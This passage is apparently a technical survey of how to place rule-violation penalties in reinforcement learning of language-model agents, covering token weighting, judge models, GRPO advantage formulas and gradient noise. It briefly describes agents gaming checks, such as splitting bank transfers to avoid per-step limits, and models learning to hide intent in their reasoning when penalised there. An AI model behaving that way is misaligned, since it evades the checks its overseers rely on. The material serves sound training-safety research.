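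Zhu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the advantage by criterion before distributing it over tokens. In the same group, without dividing by the standard deviation, the successful fix contributes $1 - 0.25 = +0.75$ and the violation contributes $-0.5 \times (1 - 0.25) = -0.375$. With equal weights, every token gets the sum, $+0.375$. If replay gives the command five times the average weight for the rule, and credit for the fix is spread evenly, the command's tokens get $0.75 - 5 \times 0.375 = -1.125$. Training then makes the command less likely and the patch more likely. In Zhu and colleagues' training runs, about half of all rollouts had such a conflict, with an overall advantage opposite in sign to the credit for at least one criterion.

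They also measure relevance differently, by comparing the model's whole next-token distribution with and without the criterion. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence $d_t$, is 0 when the distributions are identical and at most $\log 2$. The weight on token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is

$$w_t = T\,\frac{e^{\beta d_t}}{\sum_u e^{\beta d_u}},$$

so the weights average 1. With this method the policy averaged 64.5, compared with 60.3 for response-level training, and each training step took 3.8% longer. Using the change in the sampled token's log-probability instead of the divergence brought the average down to 54.2. That version gives the most weight to tokens that the criterion makes more likely, whereas a forbidden word becomes less likely.

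To check the locations, they had a language model mark the relevant words in 1,000 pairs of criterion and response, and reviewed a fifth of the marks by hand. The average divergence was higher on the marked words in 98.8% of pairs, but at least twice as high in only 47% of the medical pairs and 62% of the scientific ones. These differences are large enough to weight the update towards the right passage, but too small to isolate the span that broke the rule.

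The tilt would be even weaker in a long agent rollout. With $\beta = 5$, which Zhu and colleagues used for medicine, a token can have at most 32 times the weight of an unaffected one. For the word whose probability fell from 0.30 to 0.03, the ratio is about 1.5. Even if every token in a 12-token command had the maximum weight, the command would receive less than 0.4% of the total penalty in a rollout of 100,000 tokens. Their tests used responses of at most 4,096 tokens.

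Replay can only find tokens whose probability depends on the rule. If the model ignores or misunderstands the rule, the forbidden command is equally likely with and without it, so replay misses the violations where training is most needed. When the model does understand the rule, replay may point to a step before the violation. Once the coding agent has written a plan to clear the directory, the command may be almost certain with or without the rule, so the rule mostly changes the probability of the plan. This could be an advantage, because a local penalty would then apply to the plan.

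It isn't settled whether sensitive tokens should get more weight. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives less credit to the tokens that shift most when text is added to the prompt, and reports consistent gains over GRPO in mathematics. The added text contains hints about whether the solution was correct instead of rules, which may explain the difference. Still, a large shift shows only that the added text matters at that token, and that token may not be what broke the rule.

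Small shifts in probability may be numerical noise. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) explains that feeding the same tokens through a model again gives slightly different logits, because the order of floating-point operations depends on how the software batches and splits the text. Comparing a replay with the probabilities recorded during generation would mix this noise with the effect of the rule. *Using Experience Twice* (2026), which applies the idea to agents, replays every turn both with and without the rubric and keeps the other settings the same. This reduces the noise in the comparison, though some will remain.

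### Judge models

The most flexible way to find the faulty step is to have a language model read the transcript and identify it. The model can apply a rule about misleading a customer without anyone writing the rule as code or collecting training examples. The method's usefulness depends on how often the model identifies the right step.

The best evidence concerns mistakes in general rather than rule violations. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which people had marked the first mistake, defined as a decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and that led away from any workable solution. Six judge models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, tried to find that mistake. At best, they located it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, and accuracy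 fell as runs got longer. Two human annotators agreed well by comparison, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.73 on the mistake's position (1 would be perfect).

Rule violations should usually be easier to find than these mistakes, because the judge has the text of the rule and doesn't need to work out how the task could have been solved. Newer models may also do better. But the results give little reason to trust a general-purpose judge to identify where a long rollout went wrong.

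Judges have particular trouble with rules that require keeping track of earlier steps. Li and Shi tested a self-critic, a judge that is the same model as the policy. It could spot surface violations but almost never noticed when the agent had overwritten a file without reading it first. Neither giving it the rules nor using a larger model helped. A few lines of code can catch every such overwrite, so code is a better choice than a judge for this rule.

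Errors also come in clusters. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning. A judge that looks for the most obvious problem may therefore pick a later error instead of the one that caused it. The judge's instructions have to specify whether to return the step that broke the rule or the step that made the violation likely.

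Small specialised judges look more promising. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the human labels, and it located first mistakes better than any of the six large judges. It also worked on scientific data analysis, which its training had not included. A small model also needs less compute, which matters if the judge rereads everything so far at each step. For 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, that means processing about 5 million tokens, compared with 100,000 for reading the finished transcript once. Caching reduces the difference, but a large judge still needs a lot of compute in a run with thousands of rollouts.

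### What locator errors do in training

Li and Shi compared a rule engine with self-critics in a customer-service task. All of them applied the same kind of penalty and differed only in how they located violations. The self-critic caught every violation the rule engine found, and 94% of its flags matched the rule engine's. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

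| Locator | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Self-critic, updated with the policy | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Self-critic, frozen | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0 |

Only agents trained with the rule engine ever completed the task, and on average they committed less than half as many violations as agents trained with a self-critic. Freezing the critic made no difference, so Li and Shi attribute its worse results to false positives rather than to changes in the critic during training.

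The evidence is weaker than the averages make it look. In one of the three runs, the rule engine did about as badly as the self-critics, although Li and Shi write that the rule was decisive on every seed. This follows from the reported mean of 0.38 and standard deviation of 0.44, because three non-negative numbers with those values must include one of about 0.9 or higher. The success figures match one fully successful run and two complete failures. Freezing the critic also does not show that false positives were the cause. Adding the same proportion of false flags to the rule engine's output would test that better.

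The "false-positive rate" of about 6% is the share of *flags* that were wrong, so it depends on how common violations are. Suppose 94 of 1,000 steps are violations and the critic flags 100 steps, including all 94. It has wrongly flagged 6 of the 906 harmless steps, or 0.7%. If training then reduces violations to 10 per 1,000 steps and the critic stays the same, it will flag about 7 harmless steps for every 10 violations. The share of wrong flags will have risen from 6% to about 40%, so a locator that was accurate enough at the start of training may not be accurate enough later.

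A critic that predicts failures accurately on a fixed set of transcripts may not be useful for training. On an airline customer-service benchmark, Li and Shi's self-critic predicted certain failures with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.63, compared with 0.23 for hand-written rules. But when they trained a policy with the self-critic, the average reward fell from 0.01 to zero. With the rules, it rose from 0.10 to 0.35. Training on the task outcome alone did best, with the average reward rising from 0.09 to 0.50.

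Two experiments deliberately put the credit in the wrong places. *Rubrics to Tokens* includes a run with random token weights, and the table shows its score on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. Zhu and colleagues computed their usual weights, then shuffled them within each response. Their column shows the average over medical and scientific benchmarks.

| Token weights | IFEval | Medicine and science |
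|---|---|---|
| No training | 83.4 | 55.3 |
| Equal | 83.0 | 60.3 |
| From the locator | 85.2 | 64.5 |
| Random or shuffled | 70.4 | 53.1 |

In both cases, training with scrambled weights left the model worse than no training at all. Averaged over many scrambles and ignoring clipping, each token gets the same update as with equal weights, so the damage probably came from noise. On IFBench, however, random weights did exactly as well as equal ones, so the harm varies with the task. A locator that makes the same mistake every time also changes the average update. If the locator always mistakes clearing temporary files for a violation, the agent learns to stop clearing them.

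The damage from a misplaced flag also depends on the kind of penalty. Suppose the violation is a forbidden command at step 50 and the locator returns step 55. A return-to-go penalty still covers step 50 and everything before it. It also covers steps 51 to 55, which could not have caused the violation, but its effect on those steps averages to zero as long as the locator's delay doesn't depend on what the agent does in them. If the locator returns step 45 instead, the penalty misses steps 46 to 50, including the forbidden command. A local penalty misses the command in both cases. So if a judge can only narrow the violation down to steps 50 to 60, a return-to-go penalty should be applied at step 60.

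### Violations without a single location

Some violations have no offending span to locate. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, one requirement is to write entirely in capital letters, and the classifier marks every token as relevant, including the correctly capitalised ones. Another requirement is to begin with "My Answer:". When a response begins with "Answer:" instead, the relevance scores drop sharply across the whole text because the missing word has no token.

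*Rubrics to Tokens* standardises the scores within each response, so scores between 0.01 and 0.03 end up with the same spread as scores between 0.1 and 0.9 if their pattern is the same. When all the scores are small, the penalty will therefore fall on more or less arbitrary tokens unless the code guards against this. Zhu and colleagues' weights work better here because they are all close to 1 when the divergences are small, which makes the result close to a whole-response penalty.

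The trainer can sometimes restate an omission as an action. "The agent never ran the tests" doesn't identify a step to penalise, but "the agent submitted an untested change" identifies the submission. Li and Shi advise penalising only actions that a program can check and never a lack of progress, since an agent can avoid all unproductive steps by doing nothing. Restating the omission doesn't help much when a response leaves out a required warning. That omission becomes final only when the response ends, so a local penalty would fall on the end-of-response token and teach the model to keep writing. With a whole-response penalty, training compares the response with others that include the warning and makes those more likely.

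**Cumulative limits.** Suppose an agent may spend at most £100 and makes purchases of £60, £30 and £20. A rule engine will flag the third purchase, which takes the total over the limit. But leaving out any one purchase would have kept the agent within budget, and the flagged one is the smallest. If the penalty is included in the return-to-go, it also counts against the two earlier purchases. A penalty applied only to the third teaches the agent to be careful only when it has nearly used up its budget.

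A check on individual steps can miss harm that is divided among them. For example, a bank might require approval for transfers above £1,000. An agent that moves £10,000 in 20 transfers of £500 never triggers a check on individual transfers. Training on such a check encourages the agent to split payments, since this achieves the same result without a penalty. The rule's author could add a limit on the daily total, but the agent might then spread the transfers over several days or accounts.

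A judge that scores the complete rollout is better suited to these cases, because it can assess the combined effect of the steps without having to pick out one of the 20 transfers as the violation. If the trainer applies the judge's score to the whole response, the penalty also applies to causes that nobody thought to look for.

Judges also seem better at deciding whether a run failed than at identifying its first mistake, as Rahman and colleagues found with their six judges. They had to leave some failed runs out of their analysis of first mistakes because those runs had no single decisive mistake. In one successful run, an agent that had run out of disk space cleared the largest directory it could find. Each step looked reasonable on its own, but the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

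A trajectory-level judge can also distinguish between rollouts that contain no forbidden step. Suppose a user asks an agent to compile a file on a private individual's home, workplace and daily routine. Each lookup is permitted, and only handing over the file breaks the rule. One agent refuses at once, another spends 40 steps collecting the information and then declines to hand it over, and a third completes the request. A penalty of $\lambda = 1$ per forbidden step gives them scores of 0, 0 and −1. With the group average as the baseline, the late abort has the same advantage as the early refusal, $+0.33$, and training reinforces all 40 lookups. A judge that scores early refusal higher than a late abort might give 0, −0.6 and −1, which makes the advantages $+0.53$, $-0.07$ and $-0.47$.

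The preference for early refusal is right only if the agent could have recognised the problem early. If the user's purpose became clear at step 40, the agent did best to stop there, and penalising the first 39 steps would teach it to refuse innocent requests. Although the judge has the whole transcript, it therefore has to assess each decision on what the agent knew at the time, as Rahman and colleagues' annotators did.

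The judge's verdicts need checking too. All six judges in Rahman and colleagues' study were biased when deciding whether a run had failed, with some tending to flag good runs and others tending to miss real failures. A trainer can measure this bias before using the judge by labelling a few hundred rollouts, which is much less work than labelling every step.

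## Writing the penalty into the update

For each rollout in a group, the trainer now has a task reward and a list of flagged steps or tokens, which it must combine into one advantage per token. The calculation is short, but some versions make rule violations more likely.

### Folding the penalty into the score

The simplest method is to subtract the penalty from the task reward and run GRPO on the result. Suppose a coding agent tries to fix the same bug four times. The first two rollouts fix it, and the first also runs a forbidden command. The task rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the scores are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.375 and their standard deviation is 0.415, which gives advantages of about $+0.30$, $+1.51$, $-0.90$ and $-0.90$.

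The penalty reduces the rule-breaking rollout's advantage from $+1$ to $+0.30$. Because the advantage is still positive, the update makes all the rollout's tokens more likely, including the forbidden command. This happens for any $\lambda$ below 2/3, because the rollout's score, $1 - \lambda$, is then above the group mean, $(2 - \lambda)/4$. *TACO* (2026), a paper on tool-using agents, describes the same problem in training without a penalty. It notes that giving every token the same advantage reinforces a tool call whenever the rollout ends correctly, whether or not the call helped.

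Raising $\lambda$ fixes the sign, but above $\lambda = 2$ the group mean is negative, so the two failed attempts, which score 0, are better than average. With $\lambda = 10$, the advantages are $-1.72$, $+0.74$, $+0.49$ and $+0.49$, so a broken patch gets two-thirds as much reinforcement as a working one. If all four rollouts fail and one breaks the rule, any $\lambda$ gives the three clean failures $+0.58$ on every token.

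Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, analysed this effect for graded rewards. They prove that GRPO gives a failed rollout a positive advantage whenever it is less bad than the group average, which is common early in training, when most rollouts fail. Their remedy is to stop the baseline falling below the lowest score that counts as acceptable:

$$b = \max\big(R_{\text{min}},\ \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)\big).$$

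In the four-rollout example, a trainer who wanted to accept only clean fixes could set $R_{\text{min}} = 0.75$. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be $-0.25$, $+0.25$, $-0.75$ and $-0.75$, and the rule-breaking rollout would no longer be reinforced. Garg and colleagues tested the method on models that judge answers to coding and mathematics problems, not on rule violations, and found that it generalised better than GRPO to the subject left out of training.

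The floor can't make up for a penalty that is too small, because while it is active the baseline is a constant, and subtracting a constant leaves the average update unchanged. It helps when the violation had nothing to do with the fix. Other groups will then contain rule-breaking rollouts that fail, so the command becomes less likely on average even under plain GRPO without the division, and the floor just avoids some updates in the wrong direction. But suppose breaking the rule raises the chance of a fix from 30% to 90%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the violation adds 0.6 to the expected task reward and incurs a penalty of 0.5, so it raises the expected score by 0.1 whatever the baseline.

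### Normalising the penalty separately

The alternative is to standardise the task reward and the penalty separately within the group, then add them. The task rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 become $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$. The violation counts are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so the penalty for the first rollout is $-(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -1.73$. Keeping the two separate also lets the trainer choose which tokens receive the penalty. The pseudocode covers all three placements.

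```
# Sample G rollouts for one prompt. For rollout i and token t:
#   task[i]      task reward
#   viol[i][t]   1 on the last token of each violating step, else 0
#   span[i][t]   1 on every token of an offending span, else 0

A[i] = (task[i] - mean(task)) / std(task)    # if std is 0, A = 0
n[i] = sum of viol[i][t] over all t          # violations in rollout i
m, s = mean(n), std(n)                       # if s is 0, drop the penalty
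later[i][t] = sum of viol[i][u] over u >= t

# Use one of these lines:
whole-response:  adv[i][t] = A[i] - w * (n[i] - m) / s
return-to-go:    adv[i][t] = A[i] - w * (later[i][t] - m) / s
local:           adv[i][t] = A[i] - w * span[i][t] * (n[i] - m) / s

# Sum over the tokens that the model wrote, not tool output:
loss = -(1/L) * sum of min(rho * adv, clip(rho, 1-eps, 1+eps) * adv)
```

The divisor $L$ depends on how the trainer averages over tokens. The weight $w$ has to multiply the penalty after standardising. Multiplying the violation counts by $\lambda$ beforehand has no effect, because their standard deviation grows by the same factor. The next table gives the advantages for $w = 1$.

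| Rollout | Folded into the score | Separate, whole-response | Separate, return-to-go | Separate, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix, with violation | +0.30 | −0.73 | −0.73 up to the violation, +1.58 after | −0.73 on the span, +1 elsewhere |
| Fix, no violation | +1.51 | +1.58 | +1.58 | +1 |
| No fix (two rollouts) | −0.90 | −0.42 | −0.42 | −1 |

With a local penalty, the update makes the forbidden command less likely, while the rest of the rollout, including the working patch, keeps its $+1$. A whole-response penalty gives the patch $-0.73$ as well. Some training libraries divide by $G - 1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation, which multiplies every number in the table by 0.87.

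Published methods already use these forms for other penalties. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) passes step-level signals back to earlier steps and adds them to a separately normalised task advantage, much like the return-to-go line. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the advantages of redundant tokens once a response exceeds its length budget, as in the local line. It does not penalise wrong answers this way, but a rule penalty should apply to them too, because an agent can break the rule and also fail the task.

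*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for normalising each reward separately. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so two responses with different total rewards get the same pair of advantages however far apart the totals are. GDPO standardises each reward before adding them. With two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 2 then produce advantages twice as large as totals of 0 and 1. GDPO also standardises the sums over the whole batch, because some runs failed to converge without that step.

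In five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tool calling, their method scored higher than GRPO on both correct calls and correct format. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation matched the gain in correctness but failed to converge on the format reward. This result is relevant to rule penalties because a format check is close to a rule, although the reward applied to the whole response. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also standardises each reward and cost before combining them, and it adjusts the penalty weights during training.

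Separate normalisation is less neutral than it looks. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that it divides the weight of each reward by that reward's standard deviation. In the four-rollout group, this amounts to choosing

$$\lambda = \frac{0.5}{0.433} \approx 1.15,$$

and folding a penalty of that size into the score gives the same whole-response advantages, up to a constant factor. It is a sensible value, between the 2/3 that reverses the violator's sign and the 2 that starts to reinforce failures. But the trainer didn't choose it, and it changes from group to group. In a group of 16 with eight fixes and one violation, it would be about 2.1. With eight fixes and eight violations, it would be 1.

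### When the sign still comes out wrong

The local version can also fail. Suppose $S$ of the $G$ rollouts succeed and $K$ of them contain one violation each. A successful rollout that breaks the rule gets, on its offending span,

$$\sqrt{\frac{G - S}{S}} - w\sqrt{\frac{G - K}{K}}.$$

With $w = 1$, this is negative only if fewer rollouts break the rule than complete the task ($K < S$). If both successful rollouts in the group of four broke the rule, their spans would get $1 - 1 = 0$. If one of the failed rollouts broke it too, the spans in the successful rollouts would get about $+0.42$. If all four broke it, the penalty would disappear, because there would be no variation to standardise. The penalty is therefore weakest when violations are most common, which may well be at the start of training.

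Counting violations creates another version of the problem that Garg and colleagues identified. If the four rollouts contain 1, 3, 3 and 3 violations, the first has fewer than average, so the local line *adds* 1.73 to the advantage of its offending span. Subtracting the group mean is harmless when it applies to whatever the agent does at a step, because its effects then cancel. Here the subtraction applies only when the agent breaks the rule, so its effects don't cancel.

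A fixed negative value avoids these problems. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model for business software, describes training that overwrites the advantage of each token with malformed tool-call syntax, replacing it with a fixed negative number. These tokens then get the same penalty whether the rollout succeeded or failed, and whatever the other rollouts did. The same training run penalizes the whole response when the agent makes the same tool call twice in a row, by setting the reward for the entire rollout to 0. The report does not compare the two placements, but it shows that a trainer can choose between them for each rule.

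Overwriting seems the better default for a local penalty, while standardising is more useful for a whole-response penalty, where the comparison affects every token in the group.

### Li and Shi's two channels

Li and Shi's method, RLVP, keeps the task reward and the rule engine's output in separate channels. The task reward reaches every token in the rollout. The rule channel carries the local penalty of $-\lambda$ and a credit of $+\beta$, which goes on the tokens of any action that fulfils an outstanding obligation. Under the rule about reading files first, a compliant agent gets $+\beta$ on the read, and the write that follows gets neither penalty nor credit. The trainer normalises each channel separately before adding them, so that the task reward doesn't outweigh a rule signal that affects only a few tokens. In one of Li and Shi's ablations, training reached a set success level in half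 as many episodes when the rule signal was attached to tokens as when it was folded into the score.

Li and Shi put demonstrations near the start of training because the agent has to produce a compliant action before the credit can reinforce it. Once the agent complies consistently, they gradually reduce (anneal) the second channel's influence. When they didn't anneal it in a set of file-handling tasks, the agent drifted towards long, over-compliant episodes. This side effect is predictable when fulfilling obligations earns credit, since an agent can get more credit by reading files it doesn't need.

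Annealing the penalty is riskier than annealing the credit. If the rules are outcome-neutral, as Li and Shi describe them, the task reward gives the agent no incentive to resume breaking them. But Li and Shi also write that violations often increase apparent success. If so, removing the penalty restores the incentive to break the rules, and further training on the task reward may bring the violations back. A trainer could reduce $\beta$ to zero and keep $\lambda$, which would end the credit but still penalize violations.

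### How length averaging changes the penalty

The divisor $L$ in the pseudocode can change the size of a local penalty by a factor of 10 or more. Suppose the offending span has 20 tokens and the rollout has 2,000. The original GRPO formula divides by the length of the rollout, so a penalty of 1.73 on the span contributes

$$\frac{20 \times 1.73}{2000} \approx 0.017$$

to the rollout's average, compared with 1.73 for a whole-response penalty. If the agent ran the same command in a rollout of 200 tokens, the local penalty would contribute 0.17. The same violation therefore counts ten times as much in the short rollout, and an agent can reduce the penalty by writing more.

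Dividing by length also weakens the penalty on long failures. According to asyncwebrl's *Algorithm Design*, the documentation for a system that trains web agents, failed rollouts averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1. Dividing by length therefore weakened the update on each token of a failure by a factor of about 2.4 relative to a success, and the agent drifted towards longer rollouts. The developers replaced the length with a constant.

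Dividing by the total number of tokens in the group removes the difference between long and short rollouts of the same prompt, but the penalty still depends on their combined length. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its latest model family, uses this kind of average with 16 rollouts per prompt and roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per rollout. A 20-token span would be about one part in 100,000 of such a group. A constant divisor gives the same span the same weight in every group. It also matches the policy gradient derived at the start, which sums over tokens without dividing by length.

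Despite the dilution, a local penalty pushes each of the 20 offending tokens as much as a whole-response penalty would under the same divisor, and it leaves out the other 1,980. The span's share of the update still matters, because all the tokens share the model's parameters and many optimisers rescale the update as a whole. Much larger changes made for the task can then outweigh the small push on the command.

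One remedy is to give the span more weight. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each token's term in the loss by a weight and divides by the sum of the weights, so the loss stays about the same size. With a weight of 10 on the 20 offending tokens and 1 on the rest, the span's share rises from 1% to about 9%. Matching the total size of a whole-response penalty would take a weight of about 100, which would push each offending token 100 times as hard and could destabilise training. A penalty weight tuned for one placement will therefore not suit another, and the trainer should tune it again using the measured violation rate.

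Errors in the mask that marks the span are also easy to miss. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, the hardest bugs in this kind of training are silent implementation mistakes, such as wrong masks, rather than mathematical errors. A mask that starts one token late might cover 19 of the 20 tokens but miss the name of a destructive command. Once the agent has written that name, the remaining tokens may be almost certain, in which case nearly all the useful gradient comes from the name.

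### Clipping

The clipping limit is a fall of one fifth in a token's probability per batch. A larger penalty brings the token to that limit sooner but doesn't move the limit. If each batch stopped exactly there, lowering a command's probability from 30% to 3% would take about ten batches that contained it. In practice, a single large optimiser step can overshoot. Clipping has no effect if the trainer makes only one update per batch, as Olaleye and colleagues do, because the policy being updated is still identical to the one that generated the rollouts when the trainer computes the gradient.

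The trainer should add the penalty to the task advantage before clipping. If the code clips them as separate terms, with a task advantage of $+1$ and a penalty of $-1.73$, the penalty term stops contributing a gradient once the command's probability has fallen by a fifth. The task term still contributes one, because a term with a positive advantage is clipped only after the probability has risen by a fifth, so it pushes the probability back up. With a single combined advantage of $-0.73$, the whole gradient stops once the probability has fallen by a fifth.

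### Whether the span includes the reasoning

Agents usually write reasoning before each action, and it takes up most of their output. He, Zhu and colleagues found that actions made up 2.6% to 15.3% of the tokens in four environments, including puzzles and a simulated web shop. If actions are 4% of the output, a 20-token command comes with about 480 tokens of reasoning. Including the reasoning in the penalized span would make the span 25 times as long and change the size of the penalty accordingly.

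One reason to penalise the reasoning tokens too is that reasoning, like the plan at step 49, can make the command almost certain. But OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against strong training pressure on reasoning, because a model penalised for what it writes there can learn to hide its intent and keep misbehaving.

Restricting the penalty to the action is therefore the safer default. Results from He, Zhu and colleagues suggest that this need not make learning harder. Their method gives less weight to reasoning tokens and more to the actions a reference model is most uncertain about. It beat uniform weights in every environment they tested, and in one case raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on Sudoku from 16.2% to 81.4%. The experiments used models with at most 3 billion parameters and measured task success, so they do not show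 how well an action-only penalty removes violations.

### A target in place of a penalty

A penalty lowers the probability of what the agent did, but it doesn't specify what the agent should have done. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes a way to do both in *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026), its account of training its coding model. In its example, an agent tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on. One bad call among hundreds barely affects the final reward.

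Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a reminder that lists the available tools, into the text just before the faulty step. With the hint, the same model gives the unavailable tool a lower probability at that step and a valid tool a higher one. These probabilities become the target. The trainer then updates the model so that its probabilities at that step without the hint move towards the target, using a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. This extra loss applies only to the faulty step, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole rollout.

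To see how this differs from a penalty, suppose the agent picks the first of three tool names, two of which don't exist. The table treats each name as one token and shows the push on its logit. The penalty uses an advantage of $-1$. The hint uses the divergence from the target to the model, so its push is the target probability minus the current one.

| Tool | Current probability | Push from the penalty | Probability with the hint | Push from the hint |
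|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool, chosen | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| Another missing tool | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Valid tool | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.90 | +0.80 |

The penalty raises the logit of the other missing tool three times as much as that of the valid one, because the increase is larger for alternatives the agent was already more likely to choose. Further training would correct this once the agent had tried the second missing tool and been penalised for that too. The hint points to the valid tool straight away. Li and Shi's credit for compliant actions has a similar purpose, but the agent has to take the compliant action before it can earn the credit.

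The method works only if the hint changes the model's probabilities. If a reminder not to delete files outside the project has no effect on the model, the target is the same as its current behaviour and the update does nothing. Counterfactual replay fails in this case for the same reason. A person or program also has to find the faulty step and write a suitable hint. A hint at the step that broke the rule doesn't directly correct an earlier plan that led to the violation.

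Cursor says it used the technique for behaviours ranging from coding style to how the model communicates. Its announcement is evidence that Cursor found the method practical at scale, but it includes no comparison of training with and without the hints, so readers can't tell how much the method reduced any particular fault.

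## How placement changes gradient noise and the number of samples needed

A whole-response penalty and a return-to-go penalty have the same expected gradient but different gradient noise, which is how much the gradient estimate varies from one batch of rollouts to the next. A noisier gradient takes more rollouts to average out. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how much the noise depends on placement.

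### One risky choice among a hundred

Suppose a rollout consists of 100 independent yes-or-no choices. At one of them, the agent breaks the rule with probability 0.01. At the other 99, it picks each option with probability 0.5, and neither option breaks the rule. Each choice has its own logit, so training on one does not affect the others. The penalty weight is 1, and for now there is no task reward.

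If the baseline is the expected penalty of 0.01, a rollout's advantage is $-0.99$ when it breaks the rule and $+0.01$ when it doesn't. Under a whole-response penalty, the trainer multiplies this advantage by the gradient of every choice's log-probability. For the risky choice, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit is $+0.99$ after a violation and $-0.01$ otherwise. For a harmless choice, it is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, depending on which option the agent picked.

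| Rollout | Probability | Advantage | Push on the risky logit | Push on each harmless logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.9801 | ±0.495 |
| No violation | 0.99 | +0.01 | −0.0001 | ±0.005 |

The average push on the risky logit is $-0.0099$, which makes violations less likely. Its variance is

$$0.01 \times 0.9801^2 + 0.99 \times 0.0001^2 - 0.0099^2 \approx 0.0095.$$

The average push on a harmless logit is zero, because the two signs are equally likely. Its variance is

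$$0.01 \times 0.495^2 + 0.99 \times 0.005^2 \approx 0.00248,$$

which is small, but there are 99 harmless choices. Together they contribute 0.2450, and the total variance is 0.2545.

A local penalty leaves the risky choice's column unchanged and sets the harmless choices' column to zero, so its total variance is 0.0095. The whole-response penalty is about 27 times as noisy, and all the extra noise is on the harmless choices. A return-to-go penalty is in between. If the risky choice is at step 50, this penalty also applies to the 49 harmless choices before it.

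Averaging over $N$ rollouts divides the variance by $N$. The noise equals the signal when this reduced variance equals the square of the average push, $0.0099^2 \approx 0.000098$.

| Placement | Harmless choices penalised | Total variance | Rollouts for noise to equal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response | 99 | 0.2545 | about 2,600 |
| Return-to-go, violation at step 50 | 49 | 0.1308 | about 1,330 |
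| Local | 0 | 0.0095 | about 97 |

With a local penalty, the trainer needs about one violation on average to reach this point. With a whole-response penalty, it needs about 26. For a violation rate $q$ and $m$ penalised harmless choices, the number of rollouts is

$$N = \frac{(1-2q)^2 + m/4}{q(1-q)}.$$

The penalty weight cancels because it scales the signal and the noise equally. When violations are rare, the ratio between a whole-response and a local penalty is roughly $1 + m/4$, so it depends on the number of harmless choices, $m$, and barely on $q$.

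The $1/4$ is the value of $p(1-p)$ for an even choice, and $p(1-p)$ is much smaller for a predictable one. If the agent is 99% sure of a choice, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099, and it takes 2,500 such choices to add as much noise as the 99 even ones. Agent rollouts are long enough for the noise from predictable choices to matter. With 100,000 harmless choices, each 99% certain, the ratio would be about 1,000.

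*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem in GRPO. It splits a token's update into two parts. One comes from the token's own contribution to the result, and the other, labeled "Aliased Credit (Noise)", comes from the contributions of all the other tokens. In the model above, a harmless choice contributes nothing to the penalty, so its update is entirely aliased credit.

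### What the extra noise does

The push on the risky logit is the same under every placement. If the logits were separate, the violation rate would therefore fall equally fast under all of them, and the noise would only make the harmless choices drift at random. So a ratio of 27 does not mean that the agent learns the rule 27 times more slowly.

The trainer can reduce the drift with a lower learning rate, the factor that multiplies the gradient before the update. For example, cutting the violation rate from 1% to 0.1% means lowering the risky logit by about 2.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, each violation lowers it by about 0.1, so this takes about 23 violations. Each violation also moves every harmless logit up or down by about 0.05. After 23 violations, a harmless choice that began at 50% will typically have drifted to about 56% or 44%.

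| Learning rate | Violations needed | Rollouts needed | Typical drift from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | about 9,000 | 6 points |
| 0.01 | 230 | about 90,000 | 2 points |

Using ten times as many rollouts cuts the drift to about a third. A local penalty causes no drift in this model, so the trainer can use the higher learning rate and stop after 9,000 rollouts.

In a language model, tokens share parameters, so random updates to harmless tokens also disturb the probability of the forbidden command. A whole-response penalty can also slow learning of the rule if the trainer limits the size of each update. Under this penalty, the gradient from a rollout with a violation has a length of about 5.0, compared with 0.98 under a local penalty. If the trainer caps the length at 1, the part of the gradient that acts on the risky choice shrinks from 0.98 to about 0.2, because the harmless choices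 account for most of the length.

Noise from the task reward can make the penalty's placement nearly irrelevant. Suppose each rollout also has an even chance of earning a task reward of 1, whatever the agent chooses. This reward applies to every token wherever the penalty is placed, and its variance of 0.25 is about 25 times the penalty's. The total gradient variance is then about 6.44 with a whole-response penalty and 6.20 with a local one, a difference of 4%. If the trainer standardises the task reward and the penalty separately over a large batch, the two have equal variance, and the whole-response penalty gives about twice the gradient variance of the local one. The full factor of 27 applies only when every rollout for a prompt gets the same task reward, because the baseline then cancels that reward.

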